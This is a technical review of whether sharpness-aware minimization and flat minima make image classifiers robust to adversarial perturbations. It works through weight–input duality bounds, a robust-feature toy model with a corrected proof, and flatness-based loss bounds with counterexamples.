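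$$\text{weight change: } \; t\,(w\cdot x) - \rho\,\|x\|_2 \qquad\quad \text{input change: } \; t\,(w\cdot x) - \epsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

The weight change lowers the margin by ρ‖x‖₂. This amount does not depend on w, so every classifier loses the same amount on a given image. Training against the weight change encourages larger margins, but doubling all the weights would double the margins without making the classifier more robust to input changes. An input change lowers the margin by up to ε‖w‖_*, which would also double. Training against input changes therefore penalises large weights, and under an ℓ∞ budget the penalty is especially severe for classifiers that add up many faint inputs.

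The two linear classifiers from the earlier comparison of SGD and Adam illustrate this. Their margins were 1.01 for SGD and 2 for Adam. The worst weight change at ρ = 0.1 lowers both by about 0.1, to 0.91 and 1.90, so the Adam classifier looks safer by that test. But it is much easier to fool with an ℓ∞ attack because it has large weights on a hundred faint inputs.

Baek and colleagues wanted to explain why SAM copes well with training data in which many labels are wrong. In a linear classifier, subtracting ρ‖x‖₂ from the margin gives relatively more influence to examples that the classifier already gets right, so the classifier takes longer to fit the wrong labels. This benefit appeared only when each example had its own perturbation. In the linear experiments, using one perturbation for all the examples did no better than ordinary gradient descent.

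A second layer changes the picture. Let the network compute v·(Wx), with v the weights of the second layer. To a first approximation, the worst weight change now lowers the margin by

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\|Wx\|^2 + \|x\|^2\,\|v\|^2}$$

and this does depend on the weights. Baek and colleagues isolated the part of SAM's update that comes from perturbing the derivatives of the output, and showed that in such a network it acts roughly like a penalty on v and on the hidden activations Wx. When they trained a ResNet-18 with SAM, the last layer's weights and its incoming activations also shrank considerably. The network's gradient with respect to its input is Wᵀv, so a smaller v makes the output less sensitive to input changes, provided that W does not grow.

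### A bound on the input gradient

The same reasoning applies to deeper networks. Write the network's output as f(x) = h(W₁x), where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and h is everything after it. Let g be the gradient of h with respect to the first layer's output. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top g$$

The weight gradient has length ‖g‖‖x‖. The input gradient has length at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives the bound of Ma and Ying:

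$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\;\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

If the output is insensitive to the first layer's weights, it must also be fairly insensitive to the input, as long as ‖W₁‖ is not too large and the input is not too small. The reverse does not follow, because W₁ may shrink the particular vector g, which makes the input gradient small even when the weight gradient is large.

Ma and Ying combined this bound with a result about flatness. When a network fits its training data perfectly under the squared loss, the total curvature of the loss equals the average squared length of the output's weight gradient. By the bound, a flat minimum therefore has small input gradients at the training images. They also proved that SGD with learning rate η can remain stable at a minimum only if it is flat enough that the average squared derivative of the output with respect to each weight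 is at most 2/η.

That limit is very loose for a large network. With ten million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, it allows a weight gradient of length about 14,000. The theorem is a reason to expect larger learning rates to produce smoother networks, but it gives little indication of how smooth they will be.

The experiments are more informative than the numerical limit. Ma and Ying trained small networks with SGD at various learning rates and batch sizes, then measured the weight and input gradients on the training images. In a fully connected network trained on 5,000 images of clothing and a convolutional network trained on 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, the two gradients rose and fell together. Larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to make both smaller. A 14-layer residual network trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes gave a similar result. Ma and Ying did not train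 with SAM or attack any of the networks, so these measurements support only the argument's link between weight gradients and input gradients.

### From SAM to robustness

The bound suggests a fuller argument, though none of these papers sets it out in this form. It has three premises:

1. SAM lowers the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights.
2. The first layer's weights do not grow enough to offset this.
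3. An input gradient that is small at an image stays small throughout the attack budget.

SAM plausibly lowers the first-layer gradient, but the evidence is indirect. To a first approximation, SAM minimises the loss plus ρ times the length of the loss gradient. That gradient covers all layers, so SAM could reduce it by changing only the later ones. It is also an average over the batch, so the gradients of different examples can cancel. The loss gradient is also close to zero whenever the network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, even if the output is very sensitive. Foret and colleagues measured a large drop in curvature, but this doesn't show that the first-layer gradient fell, because they measured the curvature of the loss over all the weights together. Baek and colleagues studied the last layer rather than the first.

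The scale of the first layer's weights is a more serious concern. If a rescaling makes these weights ten times larger without changing the network's function, the gradient with respect to them falls to a tenth, but the gradient with respect to the input stays the same.

This can also happen without rescaling. The SGD and Adam classifiers can each be written as a two-layer network with one hidden unit and an outgoing weight of 1. The first-layer gradient is then x in both networks, with a length of about 1. The input gradient has a length of about 1 in the SGD network and 10 in the Adam network. The difference comes entirely from ‖W₁‖, which the first-layer gradient does not depend on.

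Ma and Ying tracked ‖W₁‖ in their fully connected network. It rose from 1.03 to 2.01 after 10,000 SGD steps, 2.26 after 20,000 and 2.27 after 50,000. This growth loosens the bound by a modest factor of 2.2. They also point out that SGD tends to keep neighbouring layers in balance when the network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The first layer is therefore unlikely to grow on its own.

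SAM might not preserve this balance. In the two-layer linear network above, the worst weight change does the least damage when ‖Wx‖ equals ‖x‖‖v‖. If ‖Wx‖ is the smaller of the two, SAM can gain flatness by enlarging W and shrinking v, with no benefit to robustness. The penalty on weight size that usually accompanies SAM works against this growth but may not prevent it. This premise would be easy to check by comparing ‖W₁‖ in networks trained with SAM and with SGD.

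The remaining premise is that the gradient stays small as the image changes. A small gradient at one point does not limit the loss a short distance away. Ma and Ying therefore assume that the weight gradient grows by no more than a constant factor when the weights move a short distance. The rank-one substitution carries this assumption over to the input and gives a limit on how much the output can change near each training image. The limit applies to a test image only if that image is close to a training image.

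The exact equivalence also gives a bound that doesn't use gradients. If the loss on an image stays low for every first-layer weight change up to size r, it stays low for every input change up to length r‖x‖/‖W₁‖. For the CIFAR image and layer in the earlier calculation, withstanding an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 would require an r of about 0.14, well within a SAM radius of 0.4.

So SAM's nominal radius is large enough to include the weight changes equivalent to even large attacks, but SAM does not make the loss low everywhere within that radius. For each batch, it uses one gradient step to find a single perturbation of all the layers together, and it lowers the loss at that point. An attacker who searches separately for each image can therefore find input changes whose equivalent weight changes SAM never tried.

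### Convolutional layers

All the exact results above assume that each connection has its own weight. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small filter at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and produces an output at each of a CIFAR image's 1,024 positions. To reproduce an attack, one change to those 27 weights would have to shift the output by the right amount at all 1,024 positions, which is impossible for most attacks. For example, an attacker can alter only one corner of an image, but changing a filter affects its output almost everywhere.

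Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no exact duality exists for a convolutional layer. They suggest looking for an approximate one by choosing the weight change that brings the layer's outputs closest to the desired ones. A single filter change might imitate a perturbation that repeats across the whole image reasonably well, but probably not one that varies from place to place.

Ma and Ying say that their framework includes convolutional networks. A convolution is indeed equivalent to multiplication by a large matrix in which each filter weight appears many times. But the gradient bound then requires a separate derivative for each entry of that matrix. The gradient for a filter weight is the sum of these derivatives over all the positions where that weight appears, and they can cancel.

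A two-pixel image shows this. Suppose a filter multiplies each pixel by the same weight, 1, and the next layer subtracts the second result from the first. For the image (1, 1), the output is 0 whatever the filter's weight is, so the gradient for that weight is zero. The bound would then imply that the input gradient is also zero, but it is (1, −1), with a length of 1.41. Ma and Ying's full theorem uses the gradient for all the network's weights, but including the second layer raises the bound only to 1, still below 1.41.

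This counterexample is not in Ma and Ying's paper and does not contradict their measurements. The weight and input gradients still rose and fell together in their two convolutional networks. A likely reason is that backpropagation computes both from the same quantity, the output's sensitivity to the first layer's results. Training that makes the later layers less sensitive will usually lower both gradients, even where no theorem guarantees it.

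## A simple model in which SAM relies more on robust features

Zhang and colleagues' second explanation for SAM's robustness, after the duality between weights and inputs, is that SAM changes which properties of an image the network relies on. They support this with theorems about a small model whose best weights one can calculate exactly. According to these theorems, SAM shifts weight towards features that an attacker cannot reverse. The direction of the shift is right for the model as they define it, but a mistake in the proof makes the shift look much larger than it is.

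### One strong feature and many weak ones

The model comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has n + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{n+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\, 1)$$

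The first feature equals the label y with probability p. Each of the others is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η is 0.1, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. The sum of 100 of them has mean 10y and standard deviation 10, so its sign is right 84% of the time.

An attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget cannot turn +1 into −1, so x₁ is a robust feature. The weak features are not robust, because the attacker can shift all of them by ε against the label. Tsipras and colleagues study budgets of at least 2η, which is enough to make the weak features point to the wrong class as strongly as they pointed to the right one. They prove that, at these budgets, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1−p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs is right on at most 19% of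 attacked ones. They conclude that useful robustness in this setting requires adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues instead assume that ε is smaller than η, so the attack shrinks the average of the weak features without reversing its sign. This assumption is reasonable because researchers have mostly measured SAM's gains at small attack budgets.

The classifier is linear, and its robust feature weight compares the weight on x₁ with the total weight on the other features:

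$$W_R = \frac{w_1}{w_2 + w_3 + \dots + w_{n+1}}$$

The weak features are interchangeable, so Zhang and colleagues give each of them a weight of 1, which makes W_R equal to w₁/n. The robust accuracy is then

$$R(w_1) = p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{n(\eta-\epsilon)+w_1}{\sqrt n}\right) + (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{n(\eta-\epsilon)-w_1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term covers the inputs on which x₁ is right, and the second covers those on which it is wrong. Raising w₁ helps with the former and hurts with the latter. As x₁ is usually right, the gain is larger at first, and robust accuracy rises with W_R. It peaks at the value that adversarial training would choose and then falls towards p, the accuracy of x₁ alone. Zhang and colleagues' theorem therefore covers only values of W_R between zero and that peak.

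The formula also assumes that the attacker does not change x₁. If the attacker could lower x₁ from 1 to 0.95, the score would fall by 0.05w₁. In the example below, this would lower the robust accuracies by less than one percentage point.

### The weights that each method chooses

Standard training in this model maximises clean accuracy, which is R with ε = 0. Write u(w) for the clean accuracy when w₁ = w. Its derivative is

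$$u'(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}\left[\,p\,e^{-(w+n\eta)^2/2n} - (1-p)\,e^{-(w-n\eta)^2/2n}\right]$$

This is zero when p/(1−p) equals exp(2ηw). Adversarial training maximises R at its own budget, which replaces η with η − ε throughout. The best weights are therefore

$$w_1^{*} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\eta}, \qquad\qquad w_1^{AT} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\eta-\epsilon)}$$

Adversarial training multiplies the standard weight by η/(η−ε), because the attack makes the weak features less informative and leaves x₁ as informative as before.

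For SAM, Zhang and colleagues choose the w₁ with the highest worst-case accuracy when w₁ can move by up to ρ in either direction. (They write ε for this radius too.) They prove that SAM gives a higher W_R than standard training, and that for a small radius

$$W_R^{SAM} \approx \left(1+\tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right) W_R^{*}$$

Setting this equal to the adversarial training result shows which radius and budget give the same W_R:

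$$2 + \frac{3}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{2\eta}{\epsilon}$$

They conclude from this that SAM needs a larger perturbation than adversarial training to reach the same W_R. Wei and colleagues had already stated these results for w₁ in the workshop paper. The 2024 paper added W_R and the theorem that connects it to robust accuracy.

As an example, let p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and n = 100, with an attack budget of 0.05:

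| Training | w₁ | W_R | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.99 | 0.110 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5, published formula | 12.82 | 0.128 | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 21.97 | 0.220 | 91.1% | 90.1% |

Under the published formula, SAM gains one point of robust accuracy and loses only 0.1 points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training gains more robust accuracy but loses more clean accuracy. The example therefore seems to reproduce the pattern Zhang and colleagues found in real networks, but SAM can't actually arrive at the value 12.82.

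### A mistake in the proof

Clean accuracy has a single peak, at w₁ = 10.99. SAM maximizes the lowest accuracy between w₁ − ρ and w₁ + ρ. If one end of this interval had lower accuracy than the other, moving the interval away from that end would raise the minimum. Both ends must therefore be equally accurate at SAM's solution, so the peak lies between them. This means w₁ must be below 10.99 + ρ, which is 11.49 for ρ = 0.5. The published formula violates this limit for any ρ above about 0.137.

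The following rederivation, which is in neither paper, shows that the formula is wrong for small radii too.

Let t be the distance from the peak, so that w = w₁* + t. At the peak, p·exp(−ηw₁*) equals (1−p)·exp(ηw₁*), and the derivative simplifies to

$$u'(w_1^*+t) \;\propto\; -\,e^{-(w_1^*+t)^2/2n}\,\sinh(\eta t)$$

Let s be the amount by which SAM moves w₁ away from the peak. Equal accuracy at the two ends means that the derivative integrates to zero between them:

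$$\int_{s-\rho}^{s+\rho} e^{-(w_1^*+t)^2/2n}\,\sinh(\eta t)\,dt = 0$$

When t is small, sinh(ηt) is close to ηt, and the exponential is close to a constant times 1 − w₁*t/n. To leading order, the condition becomes

$$\int_{s-\rho}^{s+\rho}\left(t-\frac{w_1^*}{n}\,t^2\right)dt \;\approx\; 2\rho s - \frac{2w_1^*\rho^3}{3n} = 0$$

Solving for s gives

$$s \approx \frac{\rho^2}{3n}\,w_1^*, \qquad\qquad W_R^{SAM} \approx \left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3n}\right)W_R^{*}$$

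Both papers use exp(−w²) in this integral instead of the correct exp(−w²/2n). This makes the exponential change much too quickly with w, so the shift is 2n times too large, or 200 times in the example. With the correct factor, SAM at ρ = 0.5 chooses a w₁ of about 10.995 instead of 12.82, and robust accuracy rises by about 0.006 percentage points instead of one.

SAM shifts w₁ in the same direction with the correct factor as with the wrong one, so the theorem that SAM raises W_R still holds. In both cases, the exponential is smaller to the right of the peak than to the left, so accuracy falls more slowly on the right, and SAM moves w₁ that way to balance the two ends.

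The relation between radius and budget becomes

$$1+\frac{3n}{\rho^2} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}$$

To match SAM at ρ = 0.5, adversarial training needs a budget of only about 0.00008, whereas the published relation gives 0.014. For SAM to match adversarial training at ε = 0.05, the published relation gives a radius of 1.22, but solving the equal-accuracy condition numerically, without the small-radius approximation, gives about 18. Zhang and colleagues were right that SAM has the weaker effect in this model, but the effect is far weaker than they calculated.

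An effect this small cannot explain a gain of 20 points on CIFAR-10. The model also cannot reproduce SAM's better clean accuracy. It assumes unlimited data, so standard training already finds the weight with the highest clean accuracy, and any change SAM makes must lower it. Real networks learn from a limited number of images and can overfit them, which leaves room for SAM to improve clean accuracy.

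### Perturbing all the weights

The theorem perturbs only w₁, but SAM in practice perturbs every weight. In a linear classifier, the error rate depends only on the ratios between the weights. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes no predictions, but a perturbation of fixed length then barely alters the ratios. If SAM perturbed all the weights in this model and nothing limited their size, it could lower its objective by making them larger, and W_R would approach its standard value.

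Suppose instead that the weight vector keeps its length from standard training, about 14.9 in the example. The worst perturbation then rotates the vector either towards the robust feature or away from it. Rotating it towards the robust feature changes the ratio of w₁ to the other weights more than rotating it away by the same angle. In the example, this outweighs the effect that pushed w₁ up before, so accuracy falls faster when the vector rotates towards the robust feature. If the weak features keep equal weights, an expansion like the one above gives a ratio of about 10.98 at ρ = 0.5, slightly lower than with standard training.

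With p = 0.95, the same calculation gives a slight increase. So once all the weights can change, even the direction of SAM's effect depends on the details of the model.

### A different loss and a second layer

The model also uses the error rate as its loss. Networks train on a smooth loss instead, because the error rate on a finite dataset changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. For standard training the difference hardly matters. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1 equals

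$$x_1 \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + 2\eta\,(x_2+\dots+x_{n+1})$$

The logistic loss, a standard smooth loss for two classes, is lowest when the classifier's score equals these log-odds. In the example, this again gives a weight ratio of 10.99. The calculation also justifies giving the weak features equal weights under standard training. Zhang and colleagues cite a lemma of Tsipras and colleagues for that step, but the lemma concerns a different loss with a penalty on large weights.

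The choice of loss matters more for SAM. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study SAM with the logistic loss on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Treating training as a continuous process, they prove that a linear classifier trained with SAM eventually points in the same direction as one trained with ordinary gradient descent, whatever the radius. The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, so the result does not apply to the model itself. It does apply to a finite sample from the model if a linear classifier can fit that sample perfectly, which is likely when there are more features than examples. With enough training on such a sample, SAM would give the same W_R as gradient descent.

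Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis of W_R does not carry over directly to networks with several layers, though they believe its insights do. The results of Moon and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They study a minimal two-layer network, which multiplies each input by two trainable weights and adds the results. In one demonstration, the network learns from a single positive example, (1, 2), and gradient descent trains it to rely on the second input, the larger one. An ℓ∞ attacker must then shift the inputs by 2 to change the prediction, whereas a shift of 1 would be enough if the classifier relied only on the first input.

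With a radius of 1, SAM sometimes ends up with a classifier that relies on the smaller input, or with weights that shrink to zero, depending on the starting weights and how SAM measures its radius. For the usual ℓ2 version, Moon and colleagues prove that if training drives the loss to zero and the classifier's direction converges, SAM and gradient descent reach the same direction. During training, however, the SAM network relies on the smaller inputs first and gradually shifts to the larger ones.

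For part of training, SAM makes this network less robust than gradient descent does, because of the climbing step in its update. When the two layers have equal weights, this step shrinks the weights on large inputs by a greater proportion than those on small inputs. Because the step has a fixed length, the difference is greatest while the weights are still small. The gradient at the perturbed point then favours the smaller inputs, which an attacker can reverse most easily.

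The demonstration uses one example and a radius that is large compared with the weights, so it is weak evidence of how a real image network behaves. But it shows that adding a single layer can reverse the effect that Zhang and colleagues derived.

### Which features SAM-trained networks learn

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, measured what real networks learn when two features both predict the label. In photographs of celebrities, for instance, hair colour and gender are correlated. Springer and colleagues trained networks with SGD and with SAM, tuning the learning rate for both and the radius for SAM. They then fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to each network's last-layer features, using data in which the correlation was absent. A low probe error means that the network's last layer contains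 good information about that feature. They called the feature with the lower error under SGD "easy" and the other one "hard". The probe errors, in percent, were:

| Dataset (easy feature, hard feature) | Easy, SGD | Easy, SAM | Hard, SGD | Hard, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds (bird, background) | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST (digit, photograph) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
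| FMNIST-MNIST (digit, clothing) | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM never had a higher error than SGD. The clearest improvement on a hard feature was in CelebA. The difference for the backgrounds in Waterbirds was about as large as the variation between SAM's four runs, so it may be due to chance.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a toy problem with one simple feature and one shaped like a spiral, either of which was enough to predict the label. A network trained with SGD learned the simple feature but represented the spiral poorly. A version of SAM that perturbed only the last layer learned both. Its perturbation reduced the relative weight of the simple feature. This gave more influence to examples that the network classified correctly only because of the simple feature, and it made each update improve the spiral feature more. Imposing either effect alone improved the spiral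 feature by a similar amount, and imposing both reproduced the full benefit of this version of SAM.

This is good evidence that SAM changes which features a network learns, but hard features are not necessarily robust ones. In CIFAR-MNIST, each image combines a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and the digit is the easy feature and probably also the more robust one. Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard network for digits had 29% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25/255, while their standard CIFAR-10 network had 1% at 2/255. SAM improved the network's information about the photograph, which is probably easier for an attacker to change than the digit.

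The balancing mechanism could even reduce robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' model. The strongest single feature there is x₁, so a method that holds back strong features to let weaker ones develop would tend to lower W_R. However, Springer and colleagues' probes measure what information a network's last layer contains, not how much the network's predictions depend on it. A SAM network could therefore represent fragile features better and still rely on them less.

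There is better evidence for the other half of Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that relying on robust features makes a classifier robust even without adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. In that experiment, however, the researchers excluded the weakly correlated pixels; the training method did not. An easy way to test whether SAM does anything similar would be to train the same classifier on all the pixels with SAM and check how much weight the weakly correlated ones receive.

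## Whether a flat minimum guarantees robustness to input changes

The robust-feature model says little about flatness itself. Other researchers have asked more directly whether a flat minimum makes a network robust, whichever features it relies on. The idea covers three separate claims:

- Networks at flatter minima tend to have higher robust accuracy.
- If the loss is flat in the weights, it cannot rise much when an image changes slightly.
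- A flat minimum rules out adversarial examples within a useful budget, such as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

A flat minimum does not guarantee robustness at useful perturbation budgets, because a network can be almost perfectly flat and still have a robust accuracy of 0%. The upper bound on the loss near an image holds only with a term that its best-known version leaves out. Evidence that flatter networks tend to be more robust is mixed.

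### Relative flatness at the last layer

Relative flatness, the measure of Petzka and colleagues, combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights. At the last layer of a classifier it has a simple formula. Let h be the vector of features that reaches this layer, and W the layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. The network computes the class scores Wh, and the softmax function turns them into a vector of probabilities p. In the notation of Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, the relative flatness on one example is

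$$\kappa = \|h\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(W^\top P(p)\,W\big), \qquad P(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. P(p) comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The trace measures how far apart the rows of W are for the classes to which the network assigns high probability. It is the average squared distance from the mean row to the row of a class drawn at random with probabilities p. It is close to zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to one class. Multiplying h by ten and dividing W by ten leaves κ unchanged.

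Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a simpler expression that is never smaller than κ:

$$\bar\kappa = \|W\|_F^2\,\|h\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

‖W‖_F is the length of the vector formed by all of W's entries. Walter and colleagues call this quantity relative sharpness because a small value means the loss is flat. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network gives each class 50%, 0.18 when it gives one class 90%, and 0.02 when it gives one class 99%. Neither formula includes the correct label, so confidence lowers sharpness whether or not the prediction is right.

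Opazo points out that adding the same vector to every row of W can make the simpler expression arbitrarily large without changing p or κ, since it shifts all the class scores equally. Subtracting the average row from W first removes the problem. In five CIFAR-10 networks that Opazo trained, this flaw inflated the expression by at most 12%. Overestimating sharpness also only makes a robustness guarantee more cautious, so this flaw matters less here than the one in the bound itself.

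### A bound on the loss near an image

Walter and colleagues replace an input change with a weight change, as in the earlier argument about the first layer, but they do it at the last layer. Suppose that changing an image by a distance ε moves its features by at most λε, and that h has length at least r. The new features then equal h + tAh, where A is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and t is at most λε/r. By the identity of Petzka and colleagues, this has the same effect as adding tWA to the last layer's weights. A Taylor expansion around the trained weights gives

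$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; t\,\|W\|_F\,\|\nabla_W \ell\|_F + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\bar\kappa + \text{remainder}$$

where ℓ is the loss on this one image. The remainder allows for changes in the curvature along the way. Walter and colleagues then assume that the weights are at a minimum and drop the gradient term. For K classes, m features and images rescaled to length at most 1, they arrive at

$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2\epsilon^2}{2r^2}\,\bar\kappa + \frac{Km\,\lambda^6\epsilon^3}{24\,r^3}$$

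A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means the correct class has more than half the probability. If the bound kept the loss below ln 2 for every change within the budget, none of those changes would produce an adversarial example.

Setting the bound equal to a tolerated rise τ and solving for ε gives a guaranteed radius. When the curvature term dominates, this radius is about (r/λ)√(2τ/κ̄), so a fourfold reduction in sharpness doubles it. The preprint gives a cube root instead of a square root because it divides the cubic equation by the wrong coefficient.

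Lower sharpness eventually stops helping. Even at κ̄ = 0, the cubic term limits the radius to

$$\epsilon = \frac{r}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{Km}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 10 classes, 512 features and τ = 0.69, this is 0.15r/λ². Walter and colleagues note that λ is large in realistic networks, and they do not present the bound as a tight guarantee. The bound is local because κ̄ describes the loss only at the image. Away from the image, the proof uses a worst-case assumption, and the cubic term soon dominates.

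### The missing gradient term

Opazo objects to the step that drops the gradient. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero, but each one can still be far from zero. For a small enough input change of size ε, a nonzero term proportional to ε is larger than any combination of ε² and ε³, so a bound without the gradient term fails close to the image.

His counterexample has two classes and three training points. Each input is a single number, which is also the network's only feature. All three inputs equal 1, and two of the points belong to class 1 and the other to class 0. The best any network can do is to give class 1 a probability of 2/3 at this input. The weights 0 for class 0 and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for class 1 achieve this, since

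$$p_1(x) = \frac{1}{1+2^{-x}}, \qquad p_1(1) = \frac{2}{3}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the class 1 weight is −1/3 for each of the two class 1 points and +2/3 for the other point. These sum to zero, so the weights are at a minimum, but no point has a zero gradient.

Changing one class 1 input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss from ln(1 + 2⁻¹) to ln(1 + 2⁻⁰·⁹⁹), an increase of 0.00232. For the published bound, ‖W‖² is 0.480 and the sum of p(1 − p) is 4/9, so κ̄ is 0.214. With ε = 0.01, r = 0.99 and λ = 1, the curvature term is 0.0000109 and the cubic term is less than 0.0000001. The claimed limit is therefore 0.000011, but the actual increase is more than 210 times as large. The gradient term accounts for almost all of the difference, because the loss has slope −0.231 at x = 1 and 0.231 × 0.01 is 0.00231.

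The problem remains even in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, where each example's gradient is tiny. On a confident, correct prediction, the gradient and the curvature both shrink roughly in proportion to the probability assigned to the wrong classes, so greater confidence does not make the gradient term negligible compared with the curvature term.

Opazo checked this on all 10,240 pairings of the five CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 test images. He moved the last layer's features in the direction that raised the loss fastest and compared the actual rise in loss with the curvature term. The ratios below are medians.

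| Size of change, relative to h | Pairs where the loss rose by more than the curvature term | Gradient term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

This comparison leaves out the cubic term, which could be large in a network with a large λ. The full published bound might therefore hold for some bigger changes, though only by being very loose. It would still fail for small changes.

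Opazo's repaired bound keeps the gradient. For a change d to the features,

$$\ell(h+d) - \ell(h) \;\le\; \|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between any two rows of W. In the three-point example it gives 0.0023165, just above the true rise of 0.0023158. If the tolerated rise is 0.0001, the published formula guarantees a radius of 0.030 and the repaired one a radius of 0.00043. To cover changes to the image as well, the repaired bound needs a reliable value for λ, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

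The repaired bound holds at any distance because the loss's curvature is at most D²/4 for any feature values. For the same reason, the bound no longer contains the flatness at the trained weights. It contains the image's gradient and the spread of the rows of W instead.

SAM penalises only the average gradient over a batch. If all three points in the three-point example were in one batch, that average would be zero and SAM would have no direction in which to climb, even though each point's loss is sensitive to its input. With one point per batch, SAM would climb along each point's own gradient. Luo and colleagues found that SAM improves clean accuracy more when fewer examples share a climb, which raises the question of whether the same is true of robust accuracy.

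### Flat at the data and steep at the boundary

A correct local bound does not cover larger input changes. Walter and colleagues state in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that robustness beyond a small neighbourhood requires the loss to "curve sharply away from the data manifold", the region where real images lie. Their evidence is mainly experimental, but a one-dimensional classifier shows why the curvature is needed.

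Let the probability of class 1 be 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), and place a class 1 image at x = 1 and a class 0 image at x = −1. The prediction changes at x = 0, so an attacker has to move either image by 1, whatever the value of β. Raising β from 5 to 10 lowers the curvature of the class 1 loss at the class 1 image from 0.17 to 0.0045, but raises it at the boundary from 6.25 to 25. With β = 10, the loss stays below 0.01 from x = 1 to x = 0.5. But the class 1 loss has to be high by x = −1, where the class 0 image lies, so a longer flat stretch leaves the loss less room to rise, which makes the rise steeper.

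Doubling β made the loss nearly forty times flatter at the image without making the classifier any more robust. The same is true of the last layer of a deep network. If w_j is the row of W for class j and y is the correct class, the features must move by at least

$$\min_{j\neq y}\;\frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot h}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

before the prediction changes. Multiplying W by a constant cancels out of this fraction, although it can change κ enormously.

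Walter and colleagues used such a multiplication to control flatness. They trained four kinds of convolutional network, including ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD. They then multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s, which ranged from 0.25 to 100 across the experiments. Larger values of s made the networks more confident and flatter at the images.

For the first test, they attacked the original networks with 25 steps of PGD, up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.025, a fifth of the 32/255 used in most tests of SAM. ResNet-18 still had a robust accuracy of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 under this attack. They then measured the loss of the rescaled networks along the same paths. As s grew, the rise in loss over the 25 steps shrank towards zero. At s = 50, the loss in one typical example stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. The flat stretch varied in length between images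 and tended to be longer where the sharpness at the clean image was lower, though this relation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

These results support the claim that flatness limits the loss near an image, but the rescaling left the networks' robust accuracy essentially unchanged. In a second test, ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced the original ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%. At s = 100, the measured accuracy under the same attack was 93%, equal to the clean accuracy. But every adversarial example that worked on the original network also worked on the rescaled ones, so the true robust accuracy was still 0%. PGD no longer had a usable gradient, a failure that Croce and Hein describe for networks with large output scores.

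This rules out any guarantee based on relative sharpness alone or on the curvature of the earlier layers. Walter and colleagues show that in networks made of linear or convolutional layers and ReLU units, all the curvature starts at the output and passes backwards, so if it vanishes in the last layer, it vanishes in every layer. Transformers are an exception because attention can add its own curvature.

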